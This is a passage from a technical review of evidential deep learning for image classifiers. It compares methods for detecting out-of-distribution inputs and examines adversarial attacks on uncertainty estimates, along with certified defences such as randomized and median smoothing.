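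A latent space trained for the task reduces both problems. Its features reflect what the image shows, because classification requires that information, and the space has few dimensions. In six dimensions, a standard Gaussian is only about 20 times as dense at the centre as at a typical distance from it, but in 16 dimensions, which Natural Posterior Network used for CIFAR-10, it is about 3,000 times as dense. If a latent density had this shape, an unfamiliar image whose weak features put it near the centre would get more evidence than almost all training images.

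### Feature collapse

The classification loss does not reward an encoder for keeping information that doesn't help separate the classes. Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. All training inputs have x₂ = 0, and the two classes centre on x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2. The encoder f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ separates the classes as well as any other. The input (2, 50) is unlike all the training data, but this encoder maps it to the centre of a class, where it receives as much evidence as the most typical training example.

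This failure is called feature collapse. A better flow cannot fix it, because (2, 50) and (2, 0) have the same latent vector.

Charpentier and colleagues' theorem about inputs far from the training data does not rule out the problem. In the example, multiplying (2, 50) by ever larger numbers also moves x₁ away from the classes, so the evidence tends to zero, as the theorem requires, but the evidence at (2, 50) itself is at its highest.

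### Constraints on the encoder

To prevent feature collapse, Charpentier and colleagues tried a reconstruction term that penalizes the error ‖x − d(f(x))‖², where d is a decoder. This term changes nothing in the example, because a decoder that always outputs x₂ = 0 gets x₂ right for every training input. The term preserves only the features that vary within the training data, which may explain why some features still collapsed.

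Their other remedy, the bi-Lipschitz constraint, requires that, for any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound prevents collapse. In the example, (2, 50) and (2, 0) are 50 apart, so their features must be at least 50 · L₁ apart. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Residual networks make the constraint easier to impose. Each block computes h(x) = x + g(x), and if g stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, then

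(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖.

Spectral normalization keeps c small by limiting how much each layer can stretch a vector. SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) both use it. DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained classifier and uses the negative log-density as its epistemic score. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) instead penalizes the gradient of the encoder and scores an input by its distance to a learned centre for each class.

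In practice the lower bound is weak. With c = 0.5, eight blocks are guaranteed to preserve only 0.4% of the original distance. Hofman and colleagues set SNGP's spectral norm bound to 6, which its hyperparameters allow, and for c above 1 the inequality does not rule out collapse. The encoders of Posterior Network and its successor cannot satisfy the lower bound, because they map images to far fewer dimensions.

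A drawback of the constraint is that the encoder also preserves differences between inputs that a classifier should ignore, as Charpentier and colleagues showed in a test with coloured digits.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested single-pass methods on gradually increasing distribution shifts and extended them to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The methods scaled to this task and detected OOD data well, but they were poorly calibrated under the shifts. Postels and colleagues consider this poor calibration a serious obstacle to practical use.

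Under Natural Posterior Network's formula, a good detector can be badly calibrated. In the earlier ten-class example, a decoder probability of 0.9 and 90 units of evidence gave a final probability of 0.82. If fog reduces the evidence to 10 units, the final probability drops to 0.50, even when the model is still right 90% of the time. The drop helps to detect the fog but leaves the model's confidence far below its accuracy.

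### Comparisons by other groups

Most OOD results for evidential methods come from the researchers who proposed the methods. Hofman and colleagues compared more than 20 methods under one protocol, using the hyperparameters from the original papers where available. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet50 for another 20 epochs on ImageNet. They averaged results over three runs and used equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images.

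The table gives the AUC-ROC of each method's epistemic score, or of its usual score if it has no epistemic one. The far-OOD AUC-ROC for CIFAR-10 is the average over four datasets: digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Evidential deep learning | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
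| Posterior Network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 25.6 | 22.0 | – | – |
| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| SNGP | 84.7 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of ten | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

Neither evidential deep learning nor Posterior Network beat an ordinary network on any of the four tests. On CIFAR-10 the gaps were modest, and evidential deep learning's far-OOD score varied by about two points between runs. On ImageNet, Posterior Network was barely better than guessing.

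ImageNet's large number of classes may be part of the problem. With a flat prior of 1 per class, the correct class needs 8 pseudo-counts to reach a mean probability of one half in a ten-class problem, but 998 in a thousand-class problem. Hofman and colleagues also gave Posterior Network only 16 latent dimensions for 1,000 classes, so the encoder had to fit many classes into a small space. They kept the entropy weight at 10⁻⁵. Searching over the latent dimension and entropy weight might have improved the result.

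Natural Posterior Network ranked out-of-distribution images as more familiar than in-distribution images, as it had in Shen and colleagues' experiments. It also scored lowest of all the methods on selective prediction on CIFAR-10, so poor training or an implementation flaw could explain both results. Another possible cause is the high density at the centre of a 16-dimensional latent space.

DDU almost matched the ensemble on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and beat it on far-OOD images. It also requires training only one network. On ImageNet, training took about 25 hours for an ensemble and 3 hours for a single model. Hofman and colleagues therefore recommend DDU when efficiency matters and ensembles when a user needs one method for several tasks. But on near-OOD images for ImageNet, DDU scored almost ten points below the ordinary network. A density over features detects new classes poorly when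 they share most of their features with the training classes.

Whether an evidential method beats an ensemble can also depend on how the researcher measures disagreement among the ensemble's networks. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble, with no extra training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns, then scores an image by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that these ranges allow. This score beat the ensemble's mutual information on all four tests. A score based only on whether the networks agree about the most likely class lowered the ensemble's AUC-ROC on CIFAR-100 from 90.1 to 79.9, well below evidential deep learning.

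Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, where the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty should matter most. Each method started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Averaged over the rounds, accuracy was 62.2% for evidential deep learning, 79.5% for Posterior Network and 84.3% for the ensemble. An ordinary network reached 79.4% with random images and 81.5% with the images for which its two highest class probabilities were closest. Much of the ensemble's advantage came from better classification, since it reached about 81.5% with random images alone. Across methods, choosing images by total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty.

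### Two scores that move together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) ran a broader test on ImageNet. It reimplemented Bayesian, evidential and deterministic methods and found none that provides two scores that each respond to only one source of uncertainty. The methods performed well, and about equally, on tasks that concern a prediction's overall uncertainty, but tasks that target one source were harder.

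For evidential networks, one cause is visible in the formulas. If all the evidence for an image supports one class, the parameters are (1 + e, 1, …, 1), and the largest mean probability is

1 − u · (K − 1)/K,

where u = K/(K + e) is the vacuity. With ten classes this is 1 − 0.9u. The "aleatoric" score is then a function of the epistemic one, and both rank all such images in the same order. The two can diverge only where an image has evidence for several classes, and most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have one clear label.

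### Mahalanobis distance and energy

Two simpler detectors work on any trained classifier. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a mean μ_c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and measures the distance from an input's features z to the nearest class:

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

A Gaussian's log-density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from its mean, so the Mahalanobis score is close to Posterior Network's evidence with Gaussians in place of the flows. The energy score is computed from the classifier's outputs. Shen and colleagues showed that it ranks inputs in the same way as the total evidence of a direct evidential network with exponential outputs.

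Ray compared these detectors with evidential deep learning on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The table shows AUC-ROC in whole numbers because nearly all the results come from a single training run. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of the k-th closest training image. GOEN is Ray's own method.

| Method | SVHN | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Random noise | Average |
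|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86 | 83 | 91 | 87 |
| Evidential deep learning | 84 | 80 | 94 | 86 |
| Energy | 84 | 85 | 95 | 88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61 | 57 | 86 | 68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85 | 85 | 99 | 90 |
| Ensemble of five | 88 | 88 | 89 | 88 |
| GOEN | 94 | 91 | 100 | 95 |

The vacuity of the evidential network did about as well as the energy score on house numbers and noise, and worse on the unseen object classes. The evidential network's accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 87.1% for the ordinary network, and Ray trained it with the ReLU activation, which stops some training examples from contributing any gradient. A better-trained evidential network might do better. The ordinary network was also weak, eight points less accurate than an ensemble of five such networks. Energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours relied on this network, so the table may understate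 their performance too.

GOEN combines features from a middle layer and the last layer, scales them to unit length and computes their Mahalanobis distance. A small network then merges this distance with two other scores. Ray trained that network to separate CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images and random noise, so two of the three test sets resemble its training data. A variant trained with only noise as the outliers still scored 92 on SVHN, so GOEN's lead did not come from training on SVHN images. The Mahalanobis distance of the ordinary network scored 68 on average, so how well this kind of score works depends heavily on the features and the added training.

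The middle layer helps against feature collapse because earlier layers have discarded less information. Without it, the average AUC-ROC fell from 94.8 to 92.7. Ray also tested CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls the features of each class towards their mean. It raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUC-ROC from 94.8 to 93.7. Ray concludes that clusters can be too tight for OOD detection. The evidence is thin, since the version with CenterLoss varied by 0.85 points between five runs and the version without it was run only once. If the effect is real, it is also relevant to Posterior Network, whose loss rewards concentrating each class in a small latent region.

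### A density added at prediction time

Posterior Network makes the density part of training, while DAEDL, introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024), uses a density only for prediction. DAEDL trains a direct evidential network, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class without gradient steps. For a new input, it combines a normalized density s with the network's outputs to get the Dirichlet parameters.

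If the density s lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the outputs before an exponential, a low density moves the Dirichlet parameters toward 1. For three classes with the outputs (5, 0, 0), a density of 1 gives the parameters (148, 1, 1) and a vacuity of 0.02. A density of 0.1 gives (1.65, 1, 1) and a vacuity of 0.82, and a density of 0 gives the flat Dir(1, 1, 1). This prevents the network from assigning large amounts of evidence to inputs whose features lie far from the training data, which direct evidential networks were criticized for doing.

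This design avoids training an encoder and flows jointly, but depends just as much on the features. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar image onto the features of a training class, s is high and the evidence stays high. DDU uses the same kind of density, and its weak results on near-OOD images for ImageNet suggest that DAEDL may have trouble there as well. With Yoon and Kim's density, the network's loss still determines the amount of evidence near the training data, so that evidence is not a count.

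### Uncertain inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues object to detecting OOD inputs with a supervised model. They argue that uncertainty-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure of the label, and feature-based detectors measure whether the features are unusual. Neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. Uncertainty can be high for an in-distribution input, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 0 and a 6, and low for an OOD input, such as a fox that a classifier confidently labels as a dog. A dog in a rare pose may have unusual features and still be in-distribution.

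Li and colleagues call the resulting errors irreducible and report that the common remedies do not address them. These remedies include larger models and datasets, combinations of features and outputs, training with outliers, and better representations of epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty can be low even for an input far outside the training distribution. Suppose that y = ax plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and that the training inputs are spread evenly between −4 and 4. The standard error of the predicted mean at x = 40 is about 5.2 with 100 training points and about 0.05 with a million. With a million points, almost no uncertainty about the mean of y remains at x = 40, provided that the relationship really is linear.

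With density-based evidence, the prediction at x = 40 returns to the prior however well the slope is known, because there is no training data nearby. This makes the evidence a better OOD detector than the standard error, but it also discards a prediction that may be accurate. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the user trusts the straight line outside the training range, where the training data cannot test it.

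The objection applies differently to direct evidential classifiers and density-based ones. Direct evidential networks compute vacuity from the classifier's outputs, without a density, so a fox confidently misclassified as a dog is treated as in distribution. Posterior Network and its successors flag inputs with unusual features, so they can assign low evidence to a rare but valid input, and they assign high evidence to an OOD input with ordinary features. Charpentier and colleagues accept part of this objection by defining OOD relative to a task. Under that definition, assigning the fox high evidence for "dog" is still an error, because the classifier has no correct label for it.

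## Adversarial attacks on the uncertainty estimate

The OOD inputs in the tests so far came from other datasets and were not chosen to defeat the detector. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. An attacker can target an evidential model's predicted class or its uncertainty estimate.

A label attack searches within a distance r of the original input for the point with the highest classification loss, while an uncertainty attack searches the same region for the point with the highest or lowest uncertainty score. Raising the uncertainty of an in-distribution (ID) input makes the detector reject it, and lowering the uncertainty of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input makes the detector accept it. Both attacks usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps in the direction that most improves the attacker's objective and moves back to the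 edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

Early work on evidential networks suggested that label attacks could be detected by their high uncertainty. Sensoy and colleagues claimed an advance in "endurance against adversarial perturbations". When Amini and colleagues altered the test images of their depth network with a single gradient step, epistemic uncertainty rose along with prediction error, although they did not present the result as a defence against strong attacks. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a detector of adversarial inputs for vision sensors, still credits evidential learning with more robust detection.

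Adversarial attacks that maximize the loss ln α₀ − ln α_y can be expected to produce wrong predictions with a lot of evidence, because these give the highest loss. A detector based on α₀ treats such inputs as familiar. Suppose a ten-class network assigns 90 units of evidence to the correct class, which gives a loss of 0.09. The loss rises to 2.30 if an attack removes all the evidence, to 4.61 if it moves the 90 units to a wrong class, and to 6.91 if it puts 990 units on the wrong class.

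### Four Dirichlet models under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, carried out the first large study of such attacks on Dirichlet models. The team included all three inventors of Posterior Network. They asked three questions:

1. Does high certainty still indicate a correct prediction when the input is under attack?
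2. Does uncertainty reveal label attacks?
3. Does uncertainty still separate ID from OOD inputs after an uncertainty attack?

The tests covered a Prior Network, a Posterior Network, the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, and a network distilled from an ensemble. The datasets included CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD data, and Sensorless Drive, with two classes held out. The attack radii ranged from 0.1 to 4. If the radius is the Euclidean distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 typically changes each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, and one of radius 4 by about 18.

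Certainty was a good indicator of correct predictions on clean inputs but a much worse one under label attacks. Part of the drop comes from the loss of accuracy rather than from the uncertainty estimate. With correct predictions as positives, the AUC-PR of even a random ranking falls from 90 to 10 if an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%.

The table gives AUC-PR scores from the 2020 version of the study for using differential entropy to separate label-attacked inputs from clean ones. If the two groups are equally large, a random ranking scores 50, and a ranking that places every attacked input below every clean one scores 30.7.

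| Model | CIFAR-10, r = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 4 | Sensorless Drive, r = 0.2 | Sensorless Drive, r = 0.5 | Sensorless Drive, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 56.0 | 55.6 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 53.5 |
| Posterior Network | 66.9 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 99.0 |
| Evidential network | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| Distilled network | 60.5 | 57.3 | 31.4 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 33.9 |

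Small perturbations of photographs had some detectable effect on the uncertainty estimates of three of the models. With the largest perturbations, Posterior Network and the distilled network assigned lower uncertainty to nearly every attacked photograph than to the clean ones, as the loss calculation suggests. The exception is Posterior Network on Sensorless Drive, where the largest attacks moved the measurements so far from the training data that the density fell almost to zero.

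### Moving inputs across the detector's threshold

For the third question, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked only the ID inputs or only the OOD inputs. The table gives the AUC-PR for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN using differential entropy.

| Model | No attack | ID attacked, r = 0.2 | ID attacked, r = 0.5 | OOD attacked, r = 0.2 | OOD attacked, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 54.4 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.5 |
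| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 40.7 | 23.3 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 46.5 | 34.6 |
| Distilled network | 82.8 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 57.2 | 20.8 |

The paper describes the OOD inputs as the positives, but the scores do not fit this. At the largest radii several models score 15.4, the lowest possible value if the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are the positives and the 26,032 house numbers are the negatives. If the house numbers were the positives, no ranking could score below 50.8. With the CIFAR-10 images as the positives, a random ranking scores about 28, and at a radius of 0.5 six of the eight results are worse than that.

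On Sensorless Drive, attacks on the OOD inputs reduced Posterior Network's score from 74.5 to 32.1 at a radius of 0.5, but the score recovered to 82.6 at a radius of 2 and 99.4 at a radius of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the density model explains Posterior Network's better scores under large perturbations. But every perturbation allowed at a radius of 0.5 is also allowed at a radius of 4, so the strongest attack at the larger radius is at least as damaging. The recovery therefore means that PGD missed damaging perturbations closer to the original input. Where the density is almost zero, the gradient of the evidence is also almost zero, so PGD has no useful direction in which to move the input.

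### Why the far-from-data guarantee does not help

Natural Posterior Network's guarantee for inputs infinitely far from the training data does not limit how quickly the evidence can change over the short distances an attacker uses.

In the earlier example, a class has 5,000 training examples whose latent vectors follow a six-dimensional standard Gaussian. An OOD input whose latent vector lies at a distance of 5 from the centre gets 0.00008 pseudo-counts. If the encoder stretches distances tenfold in the direction of the centre, a change of 0.5 in the input can move the latent vector to the centre, which raises the pseudo-counts to 20. In a ten-class problem, the vacuity then drops from almost 1 to 0.33. If the encoder could not stretch distances, the same change would move the latent vector by at most 0.5, and the input would still get less than 0.001 pseudo-counts. Protection against small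 perturbations therefore depends on the encoder's sensitivity, which the upper limit in a bi-Lipschitz constraint controls.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduces GOOD, a method that guarantees low confidence for every small perturbation of an OOD input, whereas earlier work had guaranteed uniform predictions far from the training data. The paper reports almost no loss of accuracy. But *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) describes the existing method for this task as hard to train and says it significantly limits accuracy. It also shows that an attacker can raise a classifier's confidence on OOD inputs even after the classifier has been trained to be unsure about them, and it breaks two published defences with better-adapted attacks.

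### Certificates from random noise

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, as the Sensorless Drive results show. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes this guarantee as a probabilistic one that the prediction stays the same within a Euclidean ball around the input.

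The smoothed model classifies many copies of an input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and outputs the majority verdict. Moving the input by a small distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the share of votes can change only by a limited amount. If the verdict has a share p of the votes, it cannot change within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

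where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. In practice p is a lower bound estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

Kopetzki and colleagues applied this to the labeling of inputs as ID or OOD. For each model, they chose the differential entropy threshold that gave the highest accuracy on validation data. They then measured the share of inputs with a certified correct label. The results for ID and OOD inputs are informative only together, because a detector that labels every input OOD is perfectly robust.

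### Training with attacks or noise

They also trained the models on attacked or noisy inputs to see whether this made the models more robust. For σ = 0.5, each cell in the table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images certified as ID, followed by the percentage of SVHN images certified as OOD.

| Added training inputs | Prior Network | Posterior Network | Evidential network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
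| None | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 13.1 / 94.3 | 53.0 / 77.6 |
| Label attacks | 31.1 / 60.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 2.4 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Uncertainty attacks | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 1.0 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Random noise | 89.3 / 38.7 | 65.3 / 73.2 | 63.9 / 85.6 | 80.5 / 45.1 |

Training on attacks made the class predictions more resistant to label attacks but did not produce a useful certified detector, because most of the detectors gave the same verdict for practically every input. At this noise level, noise-based training gave more balanced results for three of the four models. The fourth, the distilled network, became less balanced because it gained certified ID images and lost certified OOD images. After noise-based training, Posterior Network's average certified radius was 0.86 for ID images and 0.63 for OOD images. But its verdict was wrong and certified for about a third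 of the CIFAR-10 images, which Kopetzki and colleagues consider worse than an adversarial example.

At σ = 0.1, noise-based training raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that Posterior Network certified as in-distribution from 23.6% to 63.3%, but lowered the share of SVHN images it certified as out-of-distribution from 99.3% to 93.4%. The same training reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images that the Prior Network certified as in-distribution from 83.2% to 1.5%.

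The certificates partly penalize reasonable behaviour. Noise with σ = 0.5 hides most of a photograph, so a model trained only on clean photographs should treat the noisy version as unfamiliar, as Posterior Network does when it labels every image OOD. Training with noise helps because it makes noisy photographs part of the training distribution.

### Bounds on the uncertainty value itself

In the version published at the ICML conference, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) concluded that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while an approach based on median smoothing made the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing bounds a real-valued output directly. The smoothed score is the median of the scores of the noisy copies. For any perturbation shorter than D, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original scores,

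Φ(−D/σ) and Φ(D/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and D = 0.5, the bounds on the median α₀ are the 16th and 84th percentiles over the noisy copies. Suppose an OOD image has a median of 12 and an 84th percentile of 25, and the detector accepts inputs above 40. No perturbation shorter than 0.5 can raise the median above 25, so the detector will still reject the image.

*Detection as Regression* (2020), which introduced median smoothing for object detectors, explains that the mean is less suitable because a few extreme outputs can distort it and a useful bound on it requires known limits on the output. Total evidence in a direct evidential network has no upper limit, so the median suits it better.

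The main drawback is computation. As *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes, the median must be estimated from multiple noisy samples, so the model needs more than one forward pass. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies Gaussian smoothing to the related problem of certifying that the predicted class stays the same and its confidence stays within bounds.

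### Aligning the evidence of clean and attacked images

Later work by Pandey and colleagues found that the success of adversarial training with evidential models depends on the strength of the penalty on incorrect evidence, and that the training can become ineffective. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) proposes evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which adds a separate loss term for the Dirichlet parameters α. For every training image, PGD finds the small perturbation that most changes ln α, and the added term penalizes that change. If no ln α_k changes by more than 0.2, the total evidence changes by at most 22%.

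Without the alignment term, accuracy averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Aligning α instead of ln α lowered accuracy to 67.3%, and aligning the mean probabilities lowered it to 64.6%.

Sournac and colleagues evaluate the models as selective classifiers, which abstain when the entropy of the mean prediction is too high. Their main score, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the model accepts and misclassifies, averaged over every level of acceptance, and lower is better. It depends on both accuracy and how well entropy ranks the inputs. For an error rate e, a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct prediction before any error, gives e²/2, so the excess over that value measures how far the ranking is from perfect. The table applies this comparison to their results under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with basic data augmentation.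 IKL-AT is an earlier method that aligns the ordinary outputs for clean and attacked images.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | AUGRC with perfect ranking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

IKL-AT predicts more accurately than standard adversarial training but ranks its errors less well. This supports Sournac and colleagues' main finding that gains in robust accuracy often come with worse uncertainty estimates. EV-AT keeps most of the accuracy gain and ranks its errors about as well as standard adversarial training. The benchmark includes clean, attacked and corrupted images but no OOD dataset, so it does not address the third question of Kopetzki and colleagues.

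### Comparing several views of an input

In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) judge that the smoothing method of Kopetzki and colleagues still leaves significant overconfidence under attack. Their own method, C-EDL, works on an evidential network that is already trained. It creates several versions of an input through transformations that should not change its label, runs the network on each and measures how much the resulting evidence conflicts.

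C-EDL reduces the evidence when it finds conflict in its predictions for different versions of an image. One measure of conflict divides the standard deviation of each class's parameter across the versions by its mean, then averages over the classes. Suppose one version gives Dir(21,1,1) and another gives Dir(1,21,1). For the first two classes the standard deviation is 10 and the mean is 11, and for the third the standard deviation is zero, so the conflict is 0.61. α₀ is 23 for both versions, so it would not reveal the conflict on its own. A second measure rises when several classes have high evidence in the same version.

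In one example from *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (ICLR 2026), Barker and colleagues gave a picture of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits and applied increasingly strong attacks. The ordinary network's evidence rose past the acceptance threshold, while C-EDL's stayed below it. In the best cases across many datasets and attacks, C-EDL reduced coverage, the share of inputs that the model accepts, by about 55% for OOD data and 90% for adversarial data, with only a small reduction for ID data.

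C-EDL avoids retraining, but it needs one forward pass for each transformed version of the input, so it loses some of the speed advantage of evidential networks. An attacker who knows the transformations can also search for a perturbation that produces high and consistent evidence across all of them. Two earlier defences of OOD detectors failed against attacks adapted to them in this way.
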